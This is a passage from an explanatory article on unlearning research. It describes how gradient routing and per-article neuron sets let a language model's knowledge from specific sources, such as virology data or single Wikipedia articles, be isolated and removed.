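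These results measure prediction error, not performance on practical tasks. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied the method to its production models, and some harmful knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends routing to unwanted behaviour that a model learns through trial and error.

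None of these experiments shows that the reserved neurons are single-source. A virology module has 640 neurons per layer and learns from about 40 million tokens, so many facts probably share neurons inside it. Routing separates one group of sources from the rest, which is enough to delete a whole subject but not to delete one fact within it.

### Six million articles and 8,000 neurons

Reserving separate neurons for each source becomes impossible when there are millions of sources that someone might want to remove. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 neurons that were active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article also used a fixed random set of 100 neurons from the pool.

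The sets overlap, like the pairs that represented ten sources in five neurons. Each neuron in the pool is in the sets of about 75,000 articles, but two articles share only 1.25 of their 100 neurons on average. The model processes each article with only that article's set switched on, so different articles' sets are never active together.

Facts that appear in only one article tend to end up in that article's set of neurons. Every article updates the 500 shared neurons, which interferes with what they learn about any one article, while the neurons in the set receive far fewer competing updates. Facts that appear in many articles end up in the shared neurons.

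To simulate removing an article from the training data, Ghosal and colleagues replaced its set of neurons with that of the most similar other article. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article and kept those also found in others, much like a model retrained without the article. Two post-training unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates. On general language tests, the model matched a standard transformer.

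In this test the neurons stayed in the model, and only the set that selected them was missing. Permanently deleting neurons would be harder to repeat for many articles. Deleting one article's 100 neurons would take at least one neuron from about 72% of the other articles, although the average loss across all of them would be only 1.25% of the set. Deleting the neurons of 100 random articles out of 6 million would remove about 72% of the pool.
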